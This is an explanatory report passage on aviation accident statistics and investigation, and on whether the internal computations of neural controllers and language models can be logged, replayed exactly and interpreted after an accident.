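In the Washington case, that someone is Congress. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said in July 2026 that the agency could require ADS-B In on its own but would prefer direction from lawmakers. The Senate passed one bill unanimously in December 2025, but in the House it fell one vote short of the two-thirds required under a fast-track procedure. The House passed a different bill in April 2026 by 396 votes to 10. In mid-September, 20 months after the collision, Homendy and some of the victims' families were still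 asking Congress to pass a law.

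## What accident statistics say about learning from crashes

Flying has become far safer as investigators' findings have accumulated, as would be expected if those findings prevent accidents. But aircraft, training and warning systems improved over the same decades, so the accident record alone cannot show how much of the gain came from recorders and investigations.

### The long fall in risk

In August 2024, Arnold Barnett, a professor at MIT's business school, and Jan Reig Torra, a former graduate student there, published estimates of a passenger's chance of dying on a commercial flight. According to MIT News, Barnett divides deaths by boardings because this gives the fraction of passengers who died. The estimates below come from Fortune (2025) and an Agence France-Presse story that MIT News summarises.

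| Period | Boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk fell by a factor of 39 between the first period and the last, halving about every nine years on average. The improvement did not slow down as flying got safer.

The risk in 2025 was similar. ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge* gives 78 deaths per billion passengers, or about one death per 12.8 million passengers. The Air India crash at Ahmedabad accounts for 260 of the year's 387 deaths. Without it, the risk would have been about one in 39 million.

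Counts of fatal accidents in a single year are no more informative. ICAO's count fell from 10 in 2024 to 4 in 2025, while the count in IATA (2026), which also covers charter and repositioning flights, rose from 7 to 8. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) covers only jets and counts 3 for 2025, because it leaves out the Air India crash until investigators establish the cause.

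Averages over several years are more reliable than single-year figures. IATA counted one fatal airline accident for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one for every 5.6 million in 2021–2025. Its rate for all accidents fell from 3.72 per million flights in 2005 to 1.32 in 2025. The true improvement is probably larger, because IATA counts an accident if the damage exceeds $1 million, or less for cheaper aircraft, and has not raised that threshold with inflation since 2005. Some accidents that count today would not have counted then.

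### What else changed

Comparing accident rates before and after recorders were required cannot isolate the recorders' effect. American airliners had to carry them from July 1958, the year jets began regular flights across the Atlantic, so the comparison would mostly be between propeller aircraft and jets. Later recorder rules took effect gradually, while airlines were also buying aircraft with more reliable engines, moving training into simulators, and installing warnings of nearby terrain and traffic. *The Next Generation FOQA Programs*, a paper on airlines' use of flight data, credits crew training and the terrain and traffic warnings with keeping the accident rate flat from the mid-1970s.

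Airbus sorts jets into four generations by their technology and gives a ten-year average of the fatal accident rate for each.

| Generation | Examples | New technology | Fatal accidents per million flights | Ten years ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Comet, Boeing 707 | Early autopilots | 2.45 | Early 1980s |
| 2 | Boeing 727, first 737s | Better autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 | Late 2000s |
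| 3 | Boeing 757, later 737s | Electronic displays, terrain warnings | 0.14 | 2025 |
| 4 | Airbus A320, Boeing 777 | Fly-by-wire | 0.04 | 2025 |

The first two rates come from earlier periods, so they also reflect the training and air traffic control of the time. The last two cover the same ten years. Airlines flying either generation of aircraft could read the same accident reports, yet the newer generation's fatal accident rate was about a third of the older one's.

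Airlines that buy new aircraft may also be richer and better run, which would exaggerate the difference. Airbus also has an interest in the result. Its aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025, and it classifies the 737 MAX, which crashed twice in this period, as third-generation.

The breakdown by type of accident is better evidence for the technology. From the third generation to the fourth, the rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents fell by 91%, and that of runway excursions, in which an aircraft leaves the runway, by 60%. Richer airlines and better pilots should reduce both. Fly-by-wire protections against stalling, the kind that false readings triggered on Qantas 72, would explain the larger fall in loss of control. According to Airbus' *Accident Rates*, fourth-generation jets had made more than 293 million flights by the end of 2025, with no fatal loss-of-control accident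 in the last decade.

Investigators still deserve some of the credit, because several of these improvements were prompted by crashes. In 1978 a United Airlines DC-8 ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain focused on a landing gear problem. The NTSB recommended teaching captains to listen and other crew members to speak up, and United soon started the first such course. After an airliner and a small private plane collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986, Congress ordered airlines to install collision warning systems.

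Accident investigations contributed to crew training and collision warnings. Subtracting the effects of training and warnings would therefore remove part of the effect of investigations, while leaving them in would credit investigators with the work of engineers and instructors.

### Comparing airlines and regions

Routine monitoring of flight data should be easier to evaluate than crash investigation, because some airlines adopted it decades before others. British Airways and TAP Air Portugal began in the early 1960s, and more than 100 airlines had programmes by 2007, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2007).

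Aviation Today (2000) describes a chart in which foreign airlines with monitoring programmes had lower accident rates than American airlines, none of which had one. Among the airlines with a programme, those that had run it for less than seven years had the highest rate. This pattern could mean that monitoring works and airlines get better at it with practice, or that the best-run airlines started first. The chart did not match airlines by wealth, fleet or routes.

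In 2025, airlines on IATA's safety audit register had 0.98 accidents per million flights and other airlines had 2.55. It is also hard to tell how much of this difference is due to the audits, because an airline that expects to fail an audit is less likely to ask for one.

According to IATA, states had completed only 63% of the investigations into 203 accidents from 2019 to 2023. Regions differ in how often they complete investigations and in how often their airlines have accidents.

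| Region | Investigations completed, 2019–2023 | Accidents per million flights, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth of Independent States | 81% | 2.26 |
| North America | 78% | 1.33 |
| Europe | 75% | 1.11 |
| Asia-Pacific | 68% | 0.99 |
| North Asia | 67% | 0.18 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 67% | 1.01 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 60% | 2.02 |
| Africa | 19% | 9.37 |

The regional evidence that investigating accidents helps prevent them depends on Africa, which has by far the fewest completed investigations and the most accidents. Without Africa, the pattern disappears. Among the other seven regions, the one that completes the most investigations also has the highest accident rate. Poverty could explain both of Africa's figures, because many African states have little money for investigators, radar, runways or safety inspectors.

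Even with perfect data, comparing countries would miss much of the benefit of investigations, because one country's findings can prevent accidents in others. Once Australian investigators had explained the A330's dives, Airbus could correct the software for every operator, including those in countries that rarely finish a report. No regulator would allow the cleanest test of a safety recommendation, which would be to apply it to half the world's aircraft and leave a known fault in the other half.

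Case histories therefore remain the best evidence that investigations prevent accidents, because readers can trace a fault from the recorder data to the resulting redesign. The statistics are consistent with either a large or a modest effect.

### Why jetliners are more reliable than tests can show

John Downer, who studies technology and society at the University of Bristol, makes a more specific argument for investigation in *The Aviation Paradox* (2017). American regulators require a safety-critical system on an airliner to average more than a billion flight hours before failing. Downer points out that a single test system would have to run without failure for over 114,000 years to demonstrate this. Even that would be weak evidence, because a system that fails once in a billion hours on average has a 37% chance of running that long without failing, and a worse system could pass too. For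 95% confidence, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure.

Engineers get around the problem by multiplying the failure probabilities of redundant units. If two units can do the same job and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given period, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million, provided the failures are independent. But a flock of birds can stop both engines, and an engine that explodes can damage the rest of the aircraft.

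The tests themselves are also open to doubt. Regulators fire freshly killed birds into running engines, and experts still disagree about how many birds, what kind and what speed make the test realistic. Pressure tests on the Comet, the first jet airliner, did not reveal that its metal would crack at the corners of the windows, and two aircraft were lost.

Reliability gets harder to improve as the target rises. To raise a system's reliability from 99.99% to 99.999%, engineers must anticipate events that happen once in 100,000 hours instead of once in 10,000. Downer calls this the "march of nines" in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*.

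Airliners nevertheless meet the target in service, which Downer attributes to the industry learning from experience. Airlines fly similar aircraft for so many hours that rare faults appear. Investigators work out the causes, and manufacturers correct them. Because manufacturers change their designs slowly, the corrections stay useful and an old model's record is a fair guide to the next one's. For example, a lesson about how metal fatigues around a certain pattern of rivets is useful only while manufacturers keep using that pattern.

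If this is right, other industries cannot get aviation's results just by copying its certification process. Downer concludes in *Rational Accidents* that the practices behind jetliner safety transfer to other technologies much less easily than people assume. For example, there are only about 400 nuclear reactors, and they differ too much from each other for engineers to build up the same kind of experience.

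Concorde, the supersonic airliner, is Downer's example of an aircraft without that history. It made about 50,000 flights in 27 years and had one fatal crash, a rate of 20 per million flights. But one crash is very little evidence. Even at the second-generation rate of 1.11 per million, an aircraft would have about a 5% chance of crashing at least once in 50,000 flights, so bad luck is an unlikely but not negligible explanation for Concorde's record.

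Airbus's figures suggest a serious objection to the theory that slow change keeps aircraft safe. If the theory were right, the fly-by-wire generation should have been more dangerous, but it has the lowest accident rate of all. Downer replies that air forces had used fly-by-wire controls and composite materials for decades before airlines did. He acknowledges that the researchers Slayton and Spinardi found that many aviation engineers regard composites as a radical innovation, but he takes this as a sign of how conservative the industry is. His answer is too convenient, because if anyone can call a successful innovation gradual after the fact, no safe new aircraft could ever count against the theory.

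However, the accident rates are weaker evidence against Downer's argument than they appear. The figure of 0.04 covers 2016 to 2025, when the A320 had been in service for about 30 years. It shows that a new kind of aircraft can become very safe, which Downer would accept, but not that the A320 was very safe when it was new.

The 737 MAX is harder to explain. Boeing kept an old design, and a single addition, MCAS, contributed to both crashes. Downer attributes the crashes to avoidable design shortcomings and sees signs that Boeing's culture had declined. He may be right, but in that case a stable design protects passengers only if engineers examine small changes as carefully as large ones. Neither objection affects his narrower claim that nobody can establish a one-in-a-billion failure rate by testing alone.

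### Rare faults in a fleet of identical networks

Suppose a company runs 1,000 delivery vehicles for ten hours a day, all controlled by copies of the same neural network. Together they accumulate 3.65 million hours a year. If the network has one hidden fault that causes a crash once in 10 million hours on average, the chance that it has caused at least one crash after *T* hours is 1 − e<sup>−*T*/10,000,000</sup>.

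| Time in service | Fleet hours | Chance that the fault has appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 million | 17% |
| 2 years | 7.3 million | 52% |
| 5 years | 18.3 million | 84% |
| 8 years | 29.2 million | 95% |

Real faults can be even rarer. The fault in the A330's air data units occurred three times in 128 million unit hours. At that rate, this fleet would have such a fault once every almost 12 years, on average.

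If the company keeps the same network, and investigators find and correct the fault after the first crash, the fault causes only one crash. Now suppose the company replaces the network every six months, and each new one has a different fault that is equally rare. The company will retire five out of six networks before their faults appear, so those networks will seem safe. The fleet will still have a crash every 2.7 years on average, or about seven in 20 years, because each correction applies only to the network it was made for. If an investigator took the 12 months that Annex 13 allows for a final report, the company would have replaced the network twice by the time the report came out.

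Replacement also has advantages, since it removes any undiscovered fault in the old network and the next network may be better. In this example, replacement leads to fewer crashes in the long run if each network's fault is at least 18% rarer than the last one's. The company would struggle to confirm that improvement from its crash record, because each network runs for only 1.8 million hours, far too few to distinguish one crash in 10 million hours from one in 12 million.

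Some findings would remain useful after a company replaces the network involved in a crash. If investigators trace the crash to a badly placed sensor, or to training data that contained no fog, the next network will probably have the same weakness unless the company acts on the finding. A finding only about a particular set of weights stops being useful when the company replaces them, so investigators of learned systems have good reason to also examine how the company trained and tested the network.

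Identical copies make learning faster. Two airliners of the same type differ after a few years of wear and repairs, but in a fleet of 1,000 vehicles running the same software, every hour that one drives tests the software in all of them. One correction can also reach the whole fleet overnight, while even the A320 software change of November 2025 took days.

The same uniformity lets a fault appear everywhere at once. If the first heavy snow of winter triggers it, hundreds of vehicles could crash on the same day, before anyone has investigated the first crash. Metal fatigue tends to appear earliest in the most heavily used aircraft, which gives the owners of the others some warning, but copies of software do not wear out at different rates.

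A second copy of a network cannot serve as a backup, because two copies that receive the same readings will compute the same wrong command. If the chance of a wrong command is 1 in 10,000, adding a second copy leaves it at 1 in 10,000. A second network with different training would help only to the extent that it makes different mistakes, and engineers would have to measure how much the mistakes differ.

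The company could try each new network on a few vehicles first. A month's trial on 50 vehicles would add 15,000 hours of experience. That would be enough to reveal common faults, but the trial would have only about a 0.15% chance of revealing the fault in this example.

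## Whether a neural controller's internal state can be recomputed from a log

A recorder could store a neural network's activations as it runs, or store only its inputs and leave an investigator to recompute the activations after an accident. This recomputation, called replay, usually needs much less storage, but it recovers the original activations only if the investigator's copy of the network performs exactly the same computation.

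### Recomputing one step

A learned controller works in steps, often dozens a second. At each step it reads its sensors, computes a command and, if it has a memory, updates it:

(action, new memory) = *f*(weights, input, old memory, random number)

The function *f* is the network's fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and other operations. Many controllers do not use the random number, but language models use it to vary their wording.

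Activations do not appear in the equation because they are by-products of calculating *f*. Suppose the toy elevator controller has a memory *m* of 2, and the nose is 4° too high and falling at 1° a second. Anyone with the weights can recompute *a*, *b*, *c* and the command, and then the new *m*, which is 1.99. The investigator then uses 1.99 as the old memory in the next step, and can continue this way until the crash.

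A complete log therefore consists of the exact weights, every input, the initial memory and the random numbers. Computers generate random numbers from a starting value called a seed, so recording the seed is enough if the program draws the numbers in the same order. These items determine every activation in a network of any size, so size alone does not prevent recording.

A recorder that overwrites its oldest data also loses the starting memory. In the toy network this would hardly matter, because each step keeps only 90% of the old *m*, and after 50 steps only 0.5% of an error in *m* remains. Other networks can hold a value for hours, so the recorder should save a copy of the memory periodically. Saving 256 two-byte numbers once a minute takes less than 1 MB in 25 hours.

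An investigator replaying a neural network needs every reading the network used, at full precision. Ordinary flight data would not be enough. On Qantas Flight 72, for example, the recorder kept only one in 16 angle-of-attack readings.

### How much the log has to hold

A flight data recorder that stores 1,024 numbers a second, each 12 bits long, fills 138 MB in 25 hours. The table compares this with a small controller that has 40 inputs and three layers of 256 activations. The controller runs 50 times a second and uses two bytes for each number.

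| Data | Size for 25 hours |
|---|---|
| Flight data recorder | 138 MB |
| Controller's inputs | 0.36 GB |
| Controller's activations | 6.9 GB |
| Images from one 640 × 480 colour camera, 50 a second, uncompressed | 4.1 TB |

The activations take 19 times as much space as the inputs, but 6.9 GB still fits on a cheap memory card, so the designer of a small controller could record all of them. Crash-protected memory costs more, but a direct recording has an advantage over replay because it contains what the computer actually calculated, including any errors.

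Direct recording is much harder for a language model, which reads and writes text as tokens (words or pieces of words). A model with 32 layers, each producing 4,096 two-byte numbers per token, generates about 262 KB of layer outputs for every token, while the token itself takes up to four bytes. At 50 tokens a second, 25 hours of operation would produce 1.2 TB of layer outputs and 18 MB of tokens. Layer outputs are only some of the activations, and a server usually handles many conversations at once. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) calls storing all of a model's activations infeasible.

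Camera images can take up more space in a log than a network's activations. The images in the table take up 600 times as much space as the small controller's activations. Networks that process images usually have far more activations in their early layers than this controller does, but a recorder could skip those and keep only the activations from the smaller, later layers.

Video compression would shrink the log, but it discards detail, so a network rerun on the logged images would compute slightly different activations. Designers could compress every image first and feed the network the decompressed version, so that the log holds exactly what the network received, but the controller would then have to work with poorer images. They could also keep only the last half hour of uncompressed images, about 83 GB, but they would lose anything earlier, as the old 30-minute voice recorders did.

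### Why the same input can give different activations

In practice, *f* depends on the order of additions as well as the network's design, because computers round the result of every addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00 twice and gets 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.008, which it rounds to 1.01.

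Most large networks run on GPUs, chips that split a long sum into parts, add up the parts at the same time, and combine the results. How the software splits each sum depends on the chip and on how much work is waiting.

Language models often give different answers to the same question even with a fixed seed. In September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, attributed this mainly to varying server load, in an explanation quoted by Willison (2025). A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the software splits the sums differently for batches of different sizes. Many engineers had thought the cause was the GPU combining the parts of a sum in whatever order they finished, but the company found that this seldom happens in a language model.

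The company ran one input through Qwen-3-235B, a large language model, 1,000 times and got 80 different outputs, according to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025). It had set the model to always pick the most probable token, so the differences did not come from random sampling.

Rounding changes an activation only slightly, but it can affect which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study in which Yuan and colleagues tried 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. One model's accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9%, and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens.

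A single changed token alters what follows because each new token depends on the model's earlier output. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two outputs for a request typically matched for the first few hundred tokens, but had little in common after the first mismatch.

An investigator can stop this from spoiling a replay by feeding in the model's original token from the log at each step, instead of the recomputed one. A flipped token then affects only its own step. With this method and the original seed, Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched.

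When a physical controller is replayed from a log, the recorded sensor readings already reflect how the vehicle responded to the real commands, so only errors in the network's own memory can build up. An onboard controller also usually serves only that vehicle, which keeps its batch size constant, and its designer can keep the chip and software the same. Exact replay should therefore be easier for a drone than for a chatbot.

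### Logging the conditions

Even on a busy server, an operator can make exact replay possible by logging the right conditions. Cankaya ran various language models repeatedly on unmodified software and got results that were identical in every bit when the following stayed the same:

- the model of GPU
- the exact weights, in the number format used in service
- the way the operator divides the work among GPUs
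- the versions of all the software
- the batch size at each pass through the network

Only the batch size normally changes while the model is running, and recording it takes one whole number per pass. Some servers read new requests and write answers in the same pass, so their logs also need the length and status of each request. The text of the other requests never affected the result in Cankaya's tests, so an investigator would not need to read other users' conversations. This may not hold for models that send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, since Karvonen and colleagues point out that other users' requests can affect which parts a token reaches.

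Cankaya found some programs that add parts of a sum in the order they finish, but only among those for models with compressed weights. But *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports that only 16 of 20 repeated runs with a fixed model and input matched the original output, and the researchers had not identified the program responsible for the four mismatches. An operator therefore has to test its own system before relying on replay.

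The investigator also needs a GPU that rounds the same way as the original, which may be hard to find years later. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary processor. In one test, it matched all 71 million intermediate numbers from part of a small language model. So investigators could replay a network without the original type of chip, although someone would have to write such a program for each new kind of GPU.

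### Removing the variation

Engineers can also make the software split each sum the same way every time, so that the batch no longer affects the result. Thinking Machines Lab did this in 2025 with a 61.5% slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a faster version for SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, with an average slowdown of 34%. In one test of 50 trials, the normal software gave 18 different outputs and the new mode gave one.

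The slowdown can be greater on a shared server. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together and generated a total of 931 tokens a second. When one of the 11 needed a reproducible answer, the server had to use the slower programs for the whole batch, and the total fell to 415 tokens a second.

By late 2026 the overhead of reproducible text generation had dropped sharply. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) kept the fast programs and fixed only the few settings that depended on the batch. Each token took 4% to 17% longer than usual, whereas the built-in reproducible modes of two popular programs took between about 1.6 and 10 times as long. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, describes the overhead as negligible. Overhead is therefore no longer a strong argument against making text models reproducible. For models that generate images, *Reproducible by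 Seed?* (2026) found no equivalent fix that anyone had evaluated.

Some methods save money by making only selected requests reproducible. Gond and colleagues' system generates tokens at full speed, rechecks them in fixed-size groups, and rolls back when a check fails. *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the batch size and shape for a selected request. These methods suit a company that wants to repeat a test better than they suit accident investigation, because nobody knows in advance which request will lead to an accident. Airliners record every flight for the same reason. An operator could still make a whole class of requests reproducible, such as all those that move money.

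Differences between chips need a separate remedy. Cooper and colleagues wrote programs that add numbers in the same order on any GPU, and got identical results on three generations of NVIDIA GPUs. Their method covers matrix multiplications, which are most of a language model's computation, but not every operation. Using whole numbers avoids the problem because adding them involves no rounding. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports identical outputs from a language model on two different families of processor. A small controller could use the same approach if it still flies or drives well with less precise weights.

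A software update can also break reproducibility. *God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026) checked 83 published GPU programs written by AI agents and found that the batch could change the results of 19. An operator would have to repeat its replay tests after every update.

### Faults, missing inputs and changed weights

Rounding usually causes small errors in a replay, but a hardware fault can cause large ones. In a common 16-bit number format, changing a single bit turns a weight of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10<sup>38</sup>. Suppose a high-energy particle does this to the weight that multiplies *r* in the toy network's formula for *a*. With the nose 4° too high and falling at 1° a second, the formula then gives a very large negative number, which the network replaces with zero. The command, leaving out the memory, changes from −1.13° to +0.2°, so the controller gently raises the nose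 when it should lower it.

An investigator who replayed the inputs on a fault-free copy of the controller would get −1.13° and might conclude that the controller had worked correctly. Inferring a rudder's position from its pedals is the same mistake. Error-correcting memory repairs most single-bit faults, but designers cannot count on a computer to detect all its own errors. The faulty air data unit on Qantas 72, for example, stored no fault message.

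A replay also fails if the log omits something the network used. Cooper and colleagues found an easily missed example in Llama 3.2, a language model whose standard prompt template inserts the current date. When they ran tests over two calendar days, up to 37.6% of prompts gave different results on different GPUs. The same comparison showed no differences once they fixed the date.

Timing errors can also make a replay inaccurate. If a camera image arrives a few milliseconds late, the controller may reuse the previous one. An investigator working from a log that orders images by capture time would then replay that step with the wrong image. Designers can avoid this by logging each input when the network reads it, along with the step number.

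Finally, the investigator may have the wrong weights, because a company can change the model behind a name without changing the name. For this reason, the testing tool in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) logs more than the name of the model the researcher requested. A safer record is a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code that in practice changes if any weight changes. A hash can confirm that a set of weights is the right one, but nobody can rebuild the weights from it, so the company must also keep a copy of every version it has used. If a controller keeps learning in service, the log must also include every update to its weights.

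### Checking the replay against the accident

The simplest safeguard is to log the network's actual output, even though the investigator could in principle recompute it. In the flipped-bit example, the investigator would see that the logged command of +0.2° did not match the replayed −1.13°.

Logged outputs can also reveal faults outside the network. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug in Anthropic's serving software that kept its models from choosing the most likely tokens and went undetected for weeks. Rerunning the model on correct software would not have reproduced the bug, but comparing the rerun's tokens with the logged ones would have exposed it.

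An internal error may not show in the outputs straight away, because different activations can produce the same command. A recorder can therefore also store checksums, short numbers that a computer calculates from a longer set of data. For the small controller, a four-byte checksum of each layer at every step would add 54 MB in 25 hours, less than 1% of the space the activations would take. A random error would have about a 1 in 4 billion chance of leaving a given checksum unchanged. From the first mismatch, the investigator could identify the step and layer at which the two computers began to differ.

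A mismatch can help an investigator find the true activations, although it does not reveal them directly. The small controller has about 141,000 weights of 16 bits each, so there are about 2.3 million ways to flip one bit. A laptop could try them all on one step within minutes and list those that reproduce the recorded checksums. The work grows with the square of the number of weights, because a larger network has more bits to try and each trial takes longer. The search would also miss faults that affected several bits or occurred in the processor instead of the memory.

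For a language model, Cankaya suggests hashing a single set of activations near the end of the calculation, since these depend on almost everything before them. This works only if the replay is exact, because even the smallest rounding difference changes the hash completely. Karvonen and colleagues instead compress the activations into a short fingerprint that changes slightly when the activations change slightly, so an investigator can tell ordinary rounding from a real discrepancy. In their tests, the fingerprints distinguished a model with its weights compressed to four bits from the original almost perfectly after two tokens, while using the tokens alone took up to 300. The fingerprints are also 25% to 75% smaller than earlier ones, which took 5 to 20 bytes a token.

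A matching fingerprint proves only that the model would compute those activations from that text. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dishonest company could write any text, run the model on it, and produce a matching fingerprint. An accident recorder must therefore store fingerprints as events happen, somewhere the operator cannot edit them.

Investigators don't always need exact replay. If every activation differs by a tenth of a percent between two computers, an investigator can probably still learn what the network was responding to. Exactness matters most when someone suspects a hardware fault, because any difference is then evidence, and when a company disputes the findings. Operators can check whether replay works by regularly recomputing a few minutes of normal operation, which would catch hidden faults, like those in the old foil recorders, before an accident.

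### Recorders for AI agents

An AI agent is a system in which a language model acts through software tools, for example by placing orders or deleting files. Its operator often rents the model from another company, without access to its weights or batch sizes. Several recorders published in 2026 therefore keep an activity log of the inputs and outputs of the agent and its components. To repeat a run, they supply the stored responses instead of running the model again. Their developers also call this replay, although it is closer to playing back a recording.

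*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records each point at which an agent calls the model, calls a tool, or chooses its next step. Each recording takes 23 microseconds and at most 1.44 KB. A developer can then play back part of a failed run and let new code handle the rest. In one example, an agent asked to sell about $1,000 of shares reads the amount as a number of shares and sells about $190,000 worth. The developer can play back the model's mistake and run a corrected trading tool to see whether the tool would block the order.

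Chawla and Koul tested six such failures, and each corrected tool passed. They wrote the failures and corrections themselves and used simulated models, so the tests show that the mechanism works but not how often it would help with real incidents. Engineers can use this method to repeat a failure with one part changed, which a flight recorder does not let crash investigators do. However, the method leaves out what happened inside the model.

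Nakajima (2026), in *The Log is the Agent*, builds the agent around its log. Every rule, tool call and model response is an event, and the program reconstructs the agent's state from the list of events. In strict mode, it reruns the agent's code with the stored responses and stops at the first event that differs from the original. This catches code that reads a clock or another unlogged input, but only after the run is over. An engineer can also copy a run up to any event, change something, and continue from there without paying for the earlier model calls again.

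*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) focuses on whether outsiders can trust the record. The system signs and timestamps each run, and it detected all three kinds of tampering in its tests, but someone who controls the signing key can still sign a false record. In ten test scenarios, the system played back every model response without calling a model, but only two of the ten runs that used tools finished, because it did not yet supply stored tool responses. Seyedkazemi Ardebili later reported that the current version supplies some of them and stops playback with an error if the agent makes a call that is not in the record.

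An operator can check whether a log is complete before relying on it. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) describes a program that rates a replay of each recorded decision as possible, degraded or impossible, and lists the missing evidence.

These recorders reproduce an agent's conduct more reliably than rerunning the model would, because a stored response cannot change with the server's load. In the trading example, the log would prove that the model's output specified 1,000 shares, but it would not contain the activations from which the model computed that number. Investigators could recompute them only if the company that runs the model had kept the exact weights, software versions and batch sizes for that call.

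## Whether investigators can read the recomputed state

Even a perfect replay gives an investigator only numbers, and a single activation, unlike a recorded rudder position, usually has no unit or known physical effect. In the toy elevator controller, *b* is 2.0 when the nose is 4° too high and falling at 1° a second, but also when it is 6.7° too high and steady. Activations in larger networks blend many more quantities, because such a network represents more quantities than a layer has activations.

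Researchers mainly use three methods to interpret the recomputed activations. They use a probe to predict a known quantity from the activations, and a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into candidate features. Both methods show only correlation. To show cause, researchers need the third method, intervention, in which they change an activation and watch the output.

### Probes

To build a probe, a researcher runs the network on many recorded situations. For each one, the researcher saves one layer's activations and the true value of some quantity, such as the distance to the car ahead. A program then finds the weighted sum of activations that best predicts the quantity, and the researcher tests that sum on new situations.

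In the toy controller, the sum 1.27*a* + 0.79*b* gives the nose's angle above its target whenever *a* and *b* are both above zero. When *a* is 1.9 and *b* is 2.0, it correctly gives 4°. But a probe can also predict a quantity that the network never uses. If the aircraft always flew slowly when its nose was high, a probe could predict airspeed from *a* and *b*, even though this controller has no airspeed input.

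Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, found a real case in vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Probes on five such models identified the kind of instruction the robot had received with more than 99% accuracy, but the instruction often made little difference to what the robot did. On one set of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 96% of attempts with no instruction, compared with 100% with the right one. Another model, π0.5, completed the task in 29 of 30 attempts when told not to do it. The models did need the instruction when the scene left the task unclear, and on such tasks OpenVLA-OFT's success rate without one fell to 12%. After an accident, a probe could therefore show that the words "do not" had affected the model's activations, but not that they had affected the arm's movements.

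Probes may be more useful for finding what information a network lacked. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict which of 64 squares around a simulated car another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. Before collisions, the signal for the dangerous vehicle stayed weak until the last second, too late for the car to avoid it. The pattern was clearest in a model trained to imitate human drivers. A model trained by trial and error seemed to show the same pattern, but it crashed too rarely to give much data.

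A crash investigator would want to know whether the car anticipated the other vehicle, because a failure to anticipate it needs a different remedy from a failure to brake after anticipating it. However, the result is an average over many collisions, and a probe may do worse on a single crash. A probe that finds nothing is also weaker evidence than one that succeeds, since the network may hold the information in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

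### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the saved activations without any labels. It turns each set of activations *x* into a longer list of numbers, *f*<sub>1</sub>, *f*<sub>2</sub> and so on, most of them zero. It then rebuilds *x* approximately by multiplying each number by a fixed direction and adding the results:

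*x̂* = *k* + *f*<sub>1</sub>*u*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub>*u*<sub>2</sub> + …

Here *k* is a constant and each *u* is a direction, a fixed pattern across the activations. Training makes the following sum as small as possible:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub> + …)

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second penalizes using many features at once, and λ sets its weight. If training goes well, each feature corresponds to a single thing, such as a gripper closing, and a person can name the feature by looking at when it is active.

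*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule instead of a person to name features. The system, MIND, starts with a list of concepts fixed before anyone examines the activations, such as "gripper near the bowl" and "gripper closing next". It names a feature after a concept only if the concept is true almost every time the feature is active. The name counts only if it is still right at least 90% of the time on recordings that weren't used to choose it.

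On OpenVLA, a robot model, the feature names still applied with new starting positions and on a new task. The same rule assigned no names to individual neurons, random directions or the features of an untrained copy of the network. Two autoencoders trained from different random starts shared 81% to 83% of their named features, so the names do not depend much on chance.

These features can help distinguish between failures that look the same on video. Suppose a gripper closes just short of a bowl. The network may have estimated the bowl's position incorrectly, or it may have started to close the gripper too early. If "gripper closing next" is active while "gripper near the bowl" is not, MIND's output suggests that the network started to close the gripper too early.

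Researchers disagree about how general such features are. According to Ahmed and colleagues, an earlier study by Swann and colleagues found that most features in two robot models responded to only a few scenes or episodes. At most one in ten was general, and on OpenVLA fewer than one in 200. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the earlier team's method, which averaged each frame's activations into one set before training and did not test the names given to features on other episodes. They may be right, but a feature that responds to only one kitchen is no use as a recorded parameter, and whether researchers find more general ones seems to depend on the method.

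An autoencoder also discards part of the activations, and that part may matter. When Grant and colleagues averaged π0.5's activations over the steps of a planned movement and put the rebuilt version back into the model, the model's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, even though the autoencoder had captured more than 95% of the variation in the activations it was given. In a separate comparison, rebuilding each step individually kept success at 81%. An investigator should therefore check that the robot still works with the rebuilt activations before trusting an explanation based on them.

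### Interventions

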